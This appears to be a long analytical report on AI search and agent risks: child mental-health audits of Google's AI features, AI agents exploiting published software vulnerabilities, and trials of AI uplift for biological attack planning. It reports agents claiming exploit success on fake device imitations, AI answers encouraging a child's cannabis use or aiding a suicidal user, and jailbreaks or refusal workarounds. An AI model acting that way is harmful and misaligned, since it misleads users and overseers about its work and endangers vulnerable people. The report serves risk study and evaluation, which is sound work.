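For *Google Search* (2026), Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode between May and July 2026, using accounts registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. The mental health tests used 652 prompts on 13 conditions. For each feature, the researchers identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a helpline or medical referral. AI Overviews gave one for 58% of these prompts and AI Mode for 77%, so the referral was missing about 90 and 49 times, respectively.

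The results varied widely by subject. The table shows how often each feature gave a helpline or medical referral.

| Subject | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% when explicit, about 50% when indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Mania | 11% | – |

Some failures went beyond a missing referral. AI Overviews sometimes described disordered eating as normal or gave practical help to a person whose message suggested that they were planning to die. At other times it gave no answer. AI Mode once responded to an indirect sign of suicidal thoughts with links that included forums where people discuss suicide. Responses like these can be dangerous even when the pages behind them are accurate.

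AI Mode probably does better partly because it can draw on earlier messages in the conversation, while AI Overviews answers each search separately. In one series of searches, a tester asked about extreme weight loss and then about a physical symptom. AI Overviews suggested common skin conditions, while AI Mode linked the symptom to the earlier searches, recognised a possible eating disorder and urged the tester to get emergency care. When the tester asked a further question, AI Overviews gave information that could have increased the danger, and AI Mode repeated its warning.

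Memory can also make answers worse. After the 11-year-old's account mentioned a school test, AI Mode used that detail to personalise its encouragement of cannabis use. Safeguards can weaken over a conversation. *Jailbreaking LLMs in Suicide and Self-Harm Contexts* (Schoene and Canca, 2025), whose tests included the answer engine Perplexity, reports that safeguards on suicide and self-harm remained vulnerable to deliberate, multi-step attempts to bypass them.

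Google disputed Common Sense Media's findings, calling the test queries "ambiguous and contrived" and saying that it could not reproduce many of the results (eWeek, *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*, 2026). It also said that assuming a user was in crisis could itself be harmful (Education Week, 2026). Google told the researchers that it had changed how its products responded to some of the prompts, but the researchers had not checked those changes before publication.

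The objection about ambiguity partly holds for the indirect prompts, but AI Overviews also missed 29% of the explicit statements about suicide. Common Sense Media argues that offering a helpline to someone who doesn't need it does no harm, whereas Google objects to assuming that there is a crisis. A search page could show a helpline beside an ordinary answer without making that assumption, which would be less intrusive than refusing to answer or treating the user as a patient.

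This stress test does not measure how often children see such answers. Common Sense Media discloses that its institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control.

Differences in the prompts probably account for much of the gap between the 58% referral rate and the 94.9% that Agnoli and colleagues found for emergencies. HealthBench's emergency questions cover medical emergencies in general, and many of its questions describe the problem fairly fully. Common Sense Media wrote its prompts to resemble how children talk about their mental health, often briefly and indirectly. The audit also took place two months later. An AI search product may therefore be good at recognising an emergency when the user describes it, but much worse at recognising that a user is in trouble when they don't describe an emergency.

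Other AI products share this weakness. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, reports research in which chatbots were good at detecting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

### What changes on the results page

An ordinary results page can also contain bad health information, but it shows several sources and lets the user see who published each one. An AI Overview combines them into a single answer. The BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that this has turned search engines from "tools of discovery into voices of authority". Common Sense Media found that Google's AI features presented right and wrong answers with the same confidence, and gave forum posts the same standing as information from medical institutions.

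Citations can add to that authority even when they do not support the answer. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a model's answers more when they included citations, and a Pew Research Center study which found that people click on fewer links when an AI summary appears and rarely check its sources. Among overviews for the riskiest health questions, 17.6% cited no source, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. This difference was smaller among short questions.

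Some users are more careful. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, an interview study, most participants who read the overviews doubted them, and none reported ending their search with them. But only about a third of participants mentioned AI Overviews, and people may describe their habits as more careful than they are, so clicks are better evidence of what people usually do.

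Summaries also tend to leave out advice to see a professional. Hu and colleagues found such advice in only 11% of AI Overviews about pregnancy and baby care. Many of those questions may not have needed it, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when an answer should include it. Featured snippets, an older format that quotes a web page, included it even less often, in 7% of cases, so the omission is not specific to AI-written summaries. The full page behind a snippet might still have included the advice.

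For some queries, Google's conventional search shows a crisis notice, a box with verified sources of support, which Common Sense Media considers safer than an AI-written answer. In its tests on substance use, direct requests for help tended to trigger the box, but less explicit prompts did not. The low referral rates for AI Overviews may therefore come partly from the system that decides when to show the box. To show that AI answers reduced referrals, researchers would have to compare results pages for the same prompts with and without an overview.

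Users also have limited control over whether they see these answers. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), users can choose to see only web links in Google's advanced settings, but parents and schools cannot turn off the AI features. The marketing company Ahrefs analyzed 146 million results pages and found that 44.1% of medical searches produced an AI Overview, according to Search Engine Journal. The audits recorded much higher rates because they used full questions instead of short phrases.

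### Does search improve health answers?

The audits of AI Overviews don't show whether search makes the advice better or worse, because they tested only finished products. *PanCanBench*, the matched comparison described earlier, found no significant improvement from search. In a looser comparison by Agnoli and colleagues, AI Overviews scored slightly higher for accuracy than the language models in the original HealthBench tests, but lower for completeness than the best of them. Those models were about two years older, so the higher accuracy may have nothing to do with search.

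There is some evidence that an assistant with search can help people find correct information. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation of the Australian Health Care System* compared people who used Microsoft Copilot, which retrieves live web pages, with people who used Google's ordinary search. The Copilot group did better on two of eight tasks, including naming the service that handles applications for an aged care assessment, and there was no clear difference on the other six. In the researchers' preliminary tests, many other AI search tools were substantially more accurate than Copilot, so the result may understate what these tools can do. The tasks were administrative questions, which an official page usually answers in full.

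Ordinary search is not always safer than an AI assistant. In *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google for Gynecologic Cancer Information*, four physicians gave GPT-4 one of the two highest accuracy scores in 86.9% of their ratings, compared with 66.6% for Google. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the study compared an assistant with a search engine, not the same assistant with and without search.

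Newer models can also remove errors. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* tested ChatGPT on the same 61 questions in 2024 and 2026. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, which could be due to chance, and no fully accurate answer became worse. Four answers were still misleading in ways that could affect care. The model changed between the two tests, so the improvement cannot be credited to search.

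In OpenAI's comparison, the closest from a company on self-harm, ChatGPT agent gave safe answers somewhat more often than o3. As with AI Mode and AI Overviews, a product's design and training seem to matter more than whether it can search.

### Evidence of injury

The Guardian's experts, Agnoli and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Common Sense Media all judged the text of answers without following users to find out whether they acted on the advice or came to harm. Such follow-up would be difficult. Menczer argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the company's own platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. A doctor who treats a patient after a bad decision may never learn that an AI summary contributed to it.

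The absence of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence of safety. It is equally hard to estimate how many injuries AI answers prevent, for example by persuading someone with an urgent symptom to go to hospital.

In November 2026, parents sued Google, alleging that their 13-year-old had used its AI to plan suicide, according to Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026). The complaint describes thousands of messages with Gemini, many of them about anxiety, depression and suicide, as Deccan Chronicle reports in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if the parents prove them, the case would concern a long relationship with a chatbot and would not by itself show that web search made the answers more dangerous.

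## How much do web-browsing agents gain from public vulnerability details and exploit code?

Public details of a software flaw can greatly help an AI agent exploit it. In the best-known test, from 2024, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when researchers gave it a public description of each, but only one without the descriptions. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of web search, however, and the strongest models of 2026 can often attack software without a description of the flaw. In real attacks, agents have turned newly published flaws into working exploits within hours.

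### What becomes public, and who needs it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do things its owner did not intend, and an exploit is code or input that uses that flaw. The software's maker usually learns of a vulnerability first and writes a patch, an update that removes it. Many vulnerabilities then receive a number and a short description in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Researchers may also publish proof-of-concept code to show that the flaw is real. If the software is open source, anyone can compare the code before and after the patch to see what changed.

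A "one-day" vulnerability is already public, but the owner of a particular system has not yet patched it. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a "zero-day" as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. AI benchmarks use "zero-day" more loosely, for tests in which nobody tells the agent about the flaw, even if it has been public for years.

A vulnerability's public description tells administrators which versions are vulnerable, and working exploit code lets them check whether their system is exposed and whether the patch worked. According to *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), turning a report into a working demonstration by hand often takes days or weeks. The workload is also growing. In *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, Greig (2026) cites a US government count of more than 67,000 new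 CVE entries in 2026 by late September. An assistant that refused to look up vulnerabilities would slow this work, while an attacker could still open the same pages in a browser.

### GPT-4 with and without the description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent that could run code, browse websites and search the web. They tested it on copies of real software with 15 known vulnerabilities, and counted a vulnerability as exploited if at least one of five attempts worked.

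The GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities with the public description and 7% without it. Nine other models, all weaker, exploited none even with the description. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence intervals (roughly 60–98% and 0–32%) do not overlap. The 87% figure depends on allowing five attempts, since only 40% of individual attempts succeeded.

Memorized training data cannot explain the result, because the agent exploited nine of the eleven vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. For these, the description gave the model information that it could not have learned in training.

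Fang and colleagues conclude that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, but their results suggest that the description helped with both. Without it, the agent identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five.

The 80-point gap measures how much an agent gains from being told about a specific flaw, not how much it gains from search, because the researchers removed the description but left the search tool in place. Without the description, an agent may not know what to search for. A user who supplies a CVE number has already identified the flaw, and any search engine will return its description.

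An earlier paper from the same group, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), comes closer to testing retrieval. The researchers gave a GPT-4 agent documents to consult while it attacked simple practice websites, then took the documents away. The agent's success rate fell substantially, more than when they shortened its instructions, and it no longer exploited any of the hard vulnerabilities. But the researchers had chosen the documents in advance, so the agent did not have to find anything on the live web.

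### What later benchmarks supplied

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 40 critical web application vulnerabilities, using three agents based on GPT-4o. The best success rate over five attempts was 25% with the public description and 13% without it. This gap is much smaller than in the 2024 test, and it may be uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives 13% as a result with the description.

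One of the three agents did better without the description because it found an easier flaw in the same software, which counted as a success. The description directed it to a harder one. A description helps an agent that would not otherwise know where to look, but it can also narrow the search too soon.

*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that in the original version of the benchmark, an agent could pass one type of task by contacting a server directly instead of making the vulnerable application contact it. Later versions fixed this, but the early scores may be slightly too high.

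Other tests gave agents more information. *ExploitBench* (2026) describes one called CyberGym, which covers 1,507 vulnerabilities. For each one, the agent receives a description and the software's source code and has to trigger the flaw. The best early success rate was 20%.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) set agents a harder task, using 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux operating system. For each vulnerability, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. It had to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code. With a limit of two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120.

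Those results came from systems with standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the protections on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The GPT-5.5 runs averaged about $35 each, or roughly $260 per working exploit when failed runs are included, which is cheap compared with many hours of an expert's time.

At the other extreme, *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a CVE number. The agents had to gather the public information themselves, obtain the affected device's software, get it running and trigger the flaw. Five models each made three attempts at each of 30 vulnerabilities in internet-connected devices, such as routers. The agents succeeded in only 8 of the 150 pairings of model and vulnerability (5.3%).

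Most attempts failed because the agent could not obtain the device's software or could not run it without the device. A lack of published information was not the main obstacle, since the researchers had chosen vulnerabilities with plenty of public documentation. GPT-5.5, the second-best model in *ExploitGym*, reproduced only one of the 30 vulnerabilities. In 45.3% of runs, agents built an imitation of the device and demonstrated the flaw on that instead, which would mislead anyone who relied on the agent's claim of success.

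Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 80 web vulnerabilities. Agents did reasonably well on flaws in simple code libraries but consistently failed on services with several connected parts. Their performance fell by more than a third when they had incomplete login information. Login details are private, so a web search would not normally supply them.

| Test | Vulnerabilities | What the agent received about the flaw | Best result |
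|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 | Public description | 87% |
| Fang and colleagues | 15 | Nothing | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 40 | Public description | 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 40 | Nothing | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | 898 | Description, source code and triggering input | 17% |
| He and colleagues | 30 | CVE number only | 17% |

The table gives the result of the best model or agent in each test. Only the paired rows are comparable, because the software, models and definition of success differ between tests. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that the field has no standard scoring method. Some researchers run the exploits, while others only measure how closely the code resembles a known exploit.

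None of these studies compares the same agent on the same vulnerabilities with and without live search, and no published experiment appears to do so. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) lists the lack of web search as a limitation of its agent, which struggled with more complex documented vulnerabilities, and leaves adding search to future work. An experiment comparing agents with and without search would have to use very recent vulnerabilities, since the model's training data may include details of older ones, and prevent the agent from finding the benchmark's solutions online.

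### Agents in real attacks

Reports of real attacks show that agents use newly published information. In November 2026 Google's analysts described an attack system they had found on an exposed server. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it, without human involvement. This was the first time Google had seen attackers automate the whole sequence. The server also held data stolen from victims. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that such tools are fast but leave obvious traces.

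The system did not need a published exploit or even a detailed description of the flaw, because the patch showed where the flaw had been. A safeguard that blocked pages containing exploit code would not have stopped the system.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign at the end of August against software that manages office printers. One operator used several hundred agents, which wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The first break-in came less than four hours after the operator started. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

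No model could have learned about those flaws in training, so the information must have come from outside the model. The account does not establish whether the agents searched for it or the operator supplied it. This may make little difference to misuse uplift here, because a person who can run hundreds of agents can also paste in a public notice. Search would matter more to someone who did not know the flaws existed.

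On 13 November the FBI also warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source agent designed for security testing, against banks, government bodies, hospitals and other organisations since at least August, Markovic reports.

Judging by Google's figures, known flaws seem to account for much of the increase in attacks. According to Greig, the company's analysts counted 141 vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month. The analysts attribute the rise to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They suggest attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches, announcements and proof-of-concept code than to discover new vulnerabilities.

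The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers had many more flaws to choose from, so the higher count does not show that any given flaw is now more likely to be attacked.

### Is the time to exploitation shrinking?

The average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation has shrunk since 2018, but AI probably did not cause most of the change. Google's analysts measured an average of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud estimates the average at −7 days in its 2026 report on attacks, which means that attackers exploited a vulnerability an average of seven days before its patch came out.

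An average below zero cannot come from attackers reading public notices more quickly, because the official notice did not yet exist when many of the attacks began. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws 24 days before the patch and another five 10 days after it. The average is

(5 × −24 + 5 × 10) / 10 = −7 days

Many other mixtures of early and late attacks would produce the same −7. To measure what public information contributes, analysts would have to report separately on the flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure.

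The security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Greig describes a 2026 case in which an AI research agent found a flaw in a product made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had started within a week.

Defenders are much slower. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). An organisation that takes three months was already vulnerable to a skilled person who needed two weeks to write an exploit. The speed of agents therefore matters most to organisations that used to patch before an exploit was ready. For slower organisations,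 the greater danger may be that one attacker can now exploit many more flaws and attack many more targets at once.

### Models that find flaws themselves

A model needs public information less if it can find vulnerabilities on its own, and there is good evidence that some models can. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview broke into 226 systems but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 and used the intended flaw in 120. In the remaining cases, the agents usually came across a more useful flaw near the one they had been given, and occasionally they gave up on the given flaw and searched for a new one.

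*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ARTEX compromised 15 of 20 test systems (75%) without being told about their flaws. GPT-4o agents achieved 13% in *CVE-Bench* under the same rules, but on different tasks.

Neither result proves that the agents discovered anything new. All 20 test systems had published vulnerabilities, at least one dating from 2017, so the model may have remembered some of them from its training on web data. Wang and colleagues make the same point about old software versions in their own tests. A strong model may therefore not need to look up an old vulnerability.

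Attackers have also used AI to find flaws that nobody had published. In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the attackers made mistakes that probably interfered with its use. Markovic reports that zero-day exploits then rose to 22 in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. That fits poorly with the Google analysts' view that new zero-days are not driving the increase, but one month is too short to establish a trend.

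The security company VulnCheck found that just 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities have been exploited, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). That may be a high rate, since the 141 exploited vulnerabilities that Google counted amount to about 0.2% of the 67,000 new CVE entries. The comparison is rough because the two companies count exploitation differently, but AI does seem to find flaws that are useful to attackers. About half of the vulnerabilities it discovers let an attacker run code remotely, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

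Public information still matters even as people and AI agents get better at finding flaws, because each flaw that a defender finds and reports leads to another patch and another notice. In the BeyondTrust case, for example, an AI agent found the flaw and attackers exploited it after disclosure.

Stronger models may also need less information to benefit from it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software developer who knew only roughly what a vulnerability concerned, but whose agents found it before the public patch was available. In 2024, GPT-4 usually failed to exploit a flaw even after identifying it. If a rough idea of a flaw is now sometimes enough for agents to find it, withholding exploit code or detailed descriptions will protect less than it used to.

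### What refusals can and cannot prevent

AI companies can block exploit development in their own products. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests through programmes that switch off some safeguards for approved security researchers. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. The result applies to ordinary prompts, and the researchers did not report how the filters performed against attempts to evade them.

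The filters have less effect on attackers who use other models. According to Ezra and Zhang, the agents in the printer campaign ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Refusals by commercial products would not have prevented that attack, but they could have hindered a school administrator trying to check whether the school's server was vulnerable.

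Blocking exploit development is easier to justify than refusing to retrieve vulnerability notices, because an administrator can usually protect a system with the notice and the patch alone. Professional testers and others who need a working exploit can apply for approved access, although small organisations may lack the staff to apply.

Google's analysts describe a flood of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't", according to Markovic. Defenders have to test each one before dismissing it, and an agent that searches for proof-of-concept code may retrieve the broken ones along with working exploits.

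In the longer term, defenders may gain more than attackers. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects developers to use the same AI abilities to remove flaws before they release software, but warns of a dangerous period while they repair existing code. The danger will depend partly on how quickly organisations install patches, since a public patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, which remains in any system that hasn't installed it.

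## Does an assistant that searches help people more than a search engine does?

AI assistants help novices answer hard biology questions much better than a search engine does, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear gain in hands-on results. No published trial appears to compare the same assistant with and without web search, so it is unknown how much of the help comes from searching.

### Misuse uplift and the part due to search

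Misuse uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

U = P(success with the assistant) − P(success with ordinary tools)

In most trials, the comparison group can use anything on the internet except AI, such as search engines, videos and online papers. The other group usually has all of these plus an assistant.

To find the part due to search, researchers would need a third group with a closed-book version of the same assistant. In an invented example, 20% of people succeed at a task with a search engine, 30% succeed when they also have a closed-book assistant, and 33% succeed when that assistant can search too. The total uplift is

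33 − 20 = (30 − 20) + (33 − 30) = 10 + 3 = 13 percentage points

Search contributes 3 of the 13 points. Its contribution could be this small even if it greatly improved the assistant's answers, because people using an assistant that can't search can look things up themselves and paste what they find into the conversation.

Those 3 points would also combine two effects, because search can give a model more information and also make it refuse less often. If the closed-book assistant refused every request, the middle group would do about as well as people with only a search engine, and nearly all the uplift would seem to come from search. The uplift that seems to come from search therefore depends partly on whether the trial left the model's safeguards on.

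Some trials report a ratio instead of a difference. In the example, the ratio is 33 / 20 = 1.65. A ratio can make a small change look large, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the success rate but adds only a tenth of a percentage point. But if success meant thousands of deaths, that tenth of a point could matter more than a 13-point rise in the success rate for a minor fraud.

### Can public information add to the risk?

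One position is that an assistant adds little when the information is already public. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that online sources held more dangerous material than the researchers had expected, including detailed methods and troubleshooting advice that a quick search would find. Because biological attacks are nonetheless very rare, the paper concluded that a lack of something else, such as laboratory access or subject expertise, is more likely than a lack of information to hold people back.

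On this view, an assistant that searches saves a person some hours of reading on a project that would take months. Anyone determined enough to attempt it would put in those hours anyway. Search adds even less than the assistant's other abilities, because everything it retrieves was already available to the person. Refusing to retrieve public information would then mostly burden students and researchers.

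The opposing position is that public information is often unusable to the people who might misuse it. It is scattered across papers that disagree, leave out steps and assume training. A novice may not know which terms to search for, which source to trust or what is missing. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement needed to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan. SciHazard's novelty rating reflects the same concern.

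People who hold this view can also explain why attacks are rare. If the information is easy to find but hardly anyone has used it successfully, the difficulty may be in understanding it, and assistants are best at explaining things. Search would then matter because it gives the model scattered pieces of information to check and assemble.

The two sides disagree mainly about what stops people who want to carry out an attack. If the obstacle is finding information, search engines have already removed most of it. If it is judging and combining information, an assistant could help a great deal. If it is practical skill or equipment, neither tool helps much. The rarity of attacks cannot settle the dispute, since it may only mean that few people want to carry one out. Trials that compare people with and without an assistant can at least partly test these possibilities.

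### Early trials of written planning

OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Participants wrote answers to five tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat, and experts scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

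With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the researchers note that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it were the only one tested. The gain in completeness may also be partly an artifact, because a model writes down every relevant detail and a person reading web pages often doesn't.

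The biologists gained more than the students, but this doesn't show that experts benefit more, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

GPT-4 could not browse the web in this trial, so the trial measured the first step of the invented example, in which people with a search engine also get a closed-book assistant. OpenAI acknowledged that browsing could have made the model noticeably more useful.

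*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a longer exercise by the research organisation RAND, which tested teams instead of individuals and used models available in summer 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The difference in the plans' viability was not statistically significant (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time). The certification company AI CERTs reports that the plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale.

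RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. But with 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so it does not rule out a smaller one. The teams also used models with ordinary safeguards, which OpenAI suggests may partly explain why its own results were slightly more positive.

### Larger effects on biology questions

Trials of newer models found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's internal trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The size of the improvement with Claude contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Gupta and colleagues list the results with Opus 4 as 2.53 times those with the internet alone, and the results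 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as 1.70 times. However, trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants, so one or two unusually good or bad plans could have changed these ratios considerably. Participants were judged on their written plans, and it is unclear from the summaries whether Claude could search or had its safeguards on.

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI company Scale AI and at SecureBio, ran a larger trial with 57 novices. Ten had no science background and answered questions alternately with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer coding and design tasks, each either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The comparison group could search the web but had to avoid AI features such as Google's AI Overviews.

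The assistant group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. It also had Gemini Deep Research, limited to one request an hour, which makes this the clearest example of a trial where the AI could search the web.

The novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Their accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high, or an uplift of 12 percentage points in the formula's terms. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

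Experts who had only the internet answered three of the question sets in the same multiple-answer format, and the novices with AI outscored them on two. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. But the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which means many participants were not getting the best available help.

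Although the models' safeguards were on, 89.6% of participants with AI did not mention any difficulty getting past them. Some of these participants may have met refusals without commenting on them. The figure is also weak evidence about openly malicious requests, since the participants were answering difficult technical questions that a legitimate researcher might ask.

### Expert-level help without uplift

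In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, reported a much larger study of written plans. They recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of chemistry, biology, radiation or nuclear science. One group planned an attack with a search engine, and another used a model that Amazon had not yet released. A third group used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

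The study counted uplift as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans, each by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans showed the least uplift of the four subjects, although Zhang and colleagues had found large gains on biology questions.

The experts also rated how good the model's instruction was, and these ratings were a poor guide to uplift.

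| Subject | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift over a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The model's instruction was about equally good for the chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological plans improved meaningfully. A study that rated only the model's answers would have missed this difference. The result fits the view that an impressive answer can add little to what people would have found without it.

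The design has two weaknesses. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from extra time. This would exaggerate the model's effect on revised plans, although requiring new plans to improve as well reduces the problem. It is also unclear whether people with the model kept the search engine and whether the model itself could search. If neither was the case, the study compared a model alone with a search engine alone and may have understated what a person could do with both.

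Amazon added training and filters to address the radiological results before releasing the model. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### The laboratory trial

Written answers can't show whether a person could carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Active Site, a research nonprofit, with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, using low-risk materials. They had no instructions and had to work out what to do and which supplies to request.

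The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They blocked AI tools for the first group, including AI summaries on search pages. The models had no safety classifiers, and the researchers do not report whether the models' own search features were on. Staff measured the physical results without knowing which group each sample came from.

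Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The estimated uplift is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because the interval includes a gain of 6.9 points, which would have roughly doubled the internet group's success rate. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed and had chosen the size of the trial accordingly. In a companion study, biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

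The individual tasks suggest a modest benefit, with higher success rates among people with AI on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and those with AI finished about six days sooner. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The team decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

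Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why the overall figure is so uncertain. Participants had to complete every core task to succeed, and so few did that one or two lucky participants could change which group did better.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

A good plan is only one part of physical success. Suppose an assistant raises the chance that a novice produces a workable plan from 20% to 60%, and a novice with a workable plan carries it out successfully 10% of the time. A written test would show an uplift of 40 points. The chance of physical success would rise only from

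0.20 × 0.10 = 2% to 0.60 × 0.10 = 6%

which is an uplift of 4 points. A laboratory trial might easily miss a change of that size, even though success has become three times as likely.

Novices lack some knowledge that is hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. Experts write benchmark questions using the right terms and including the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

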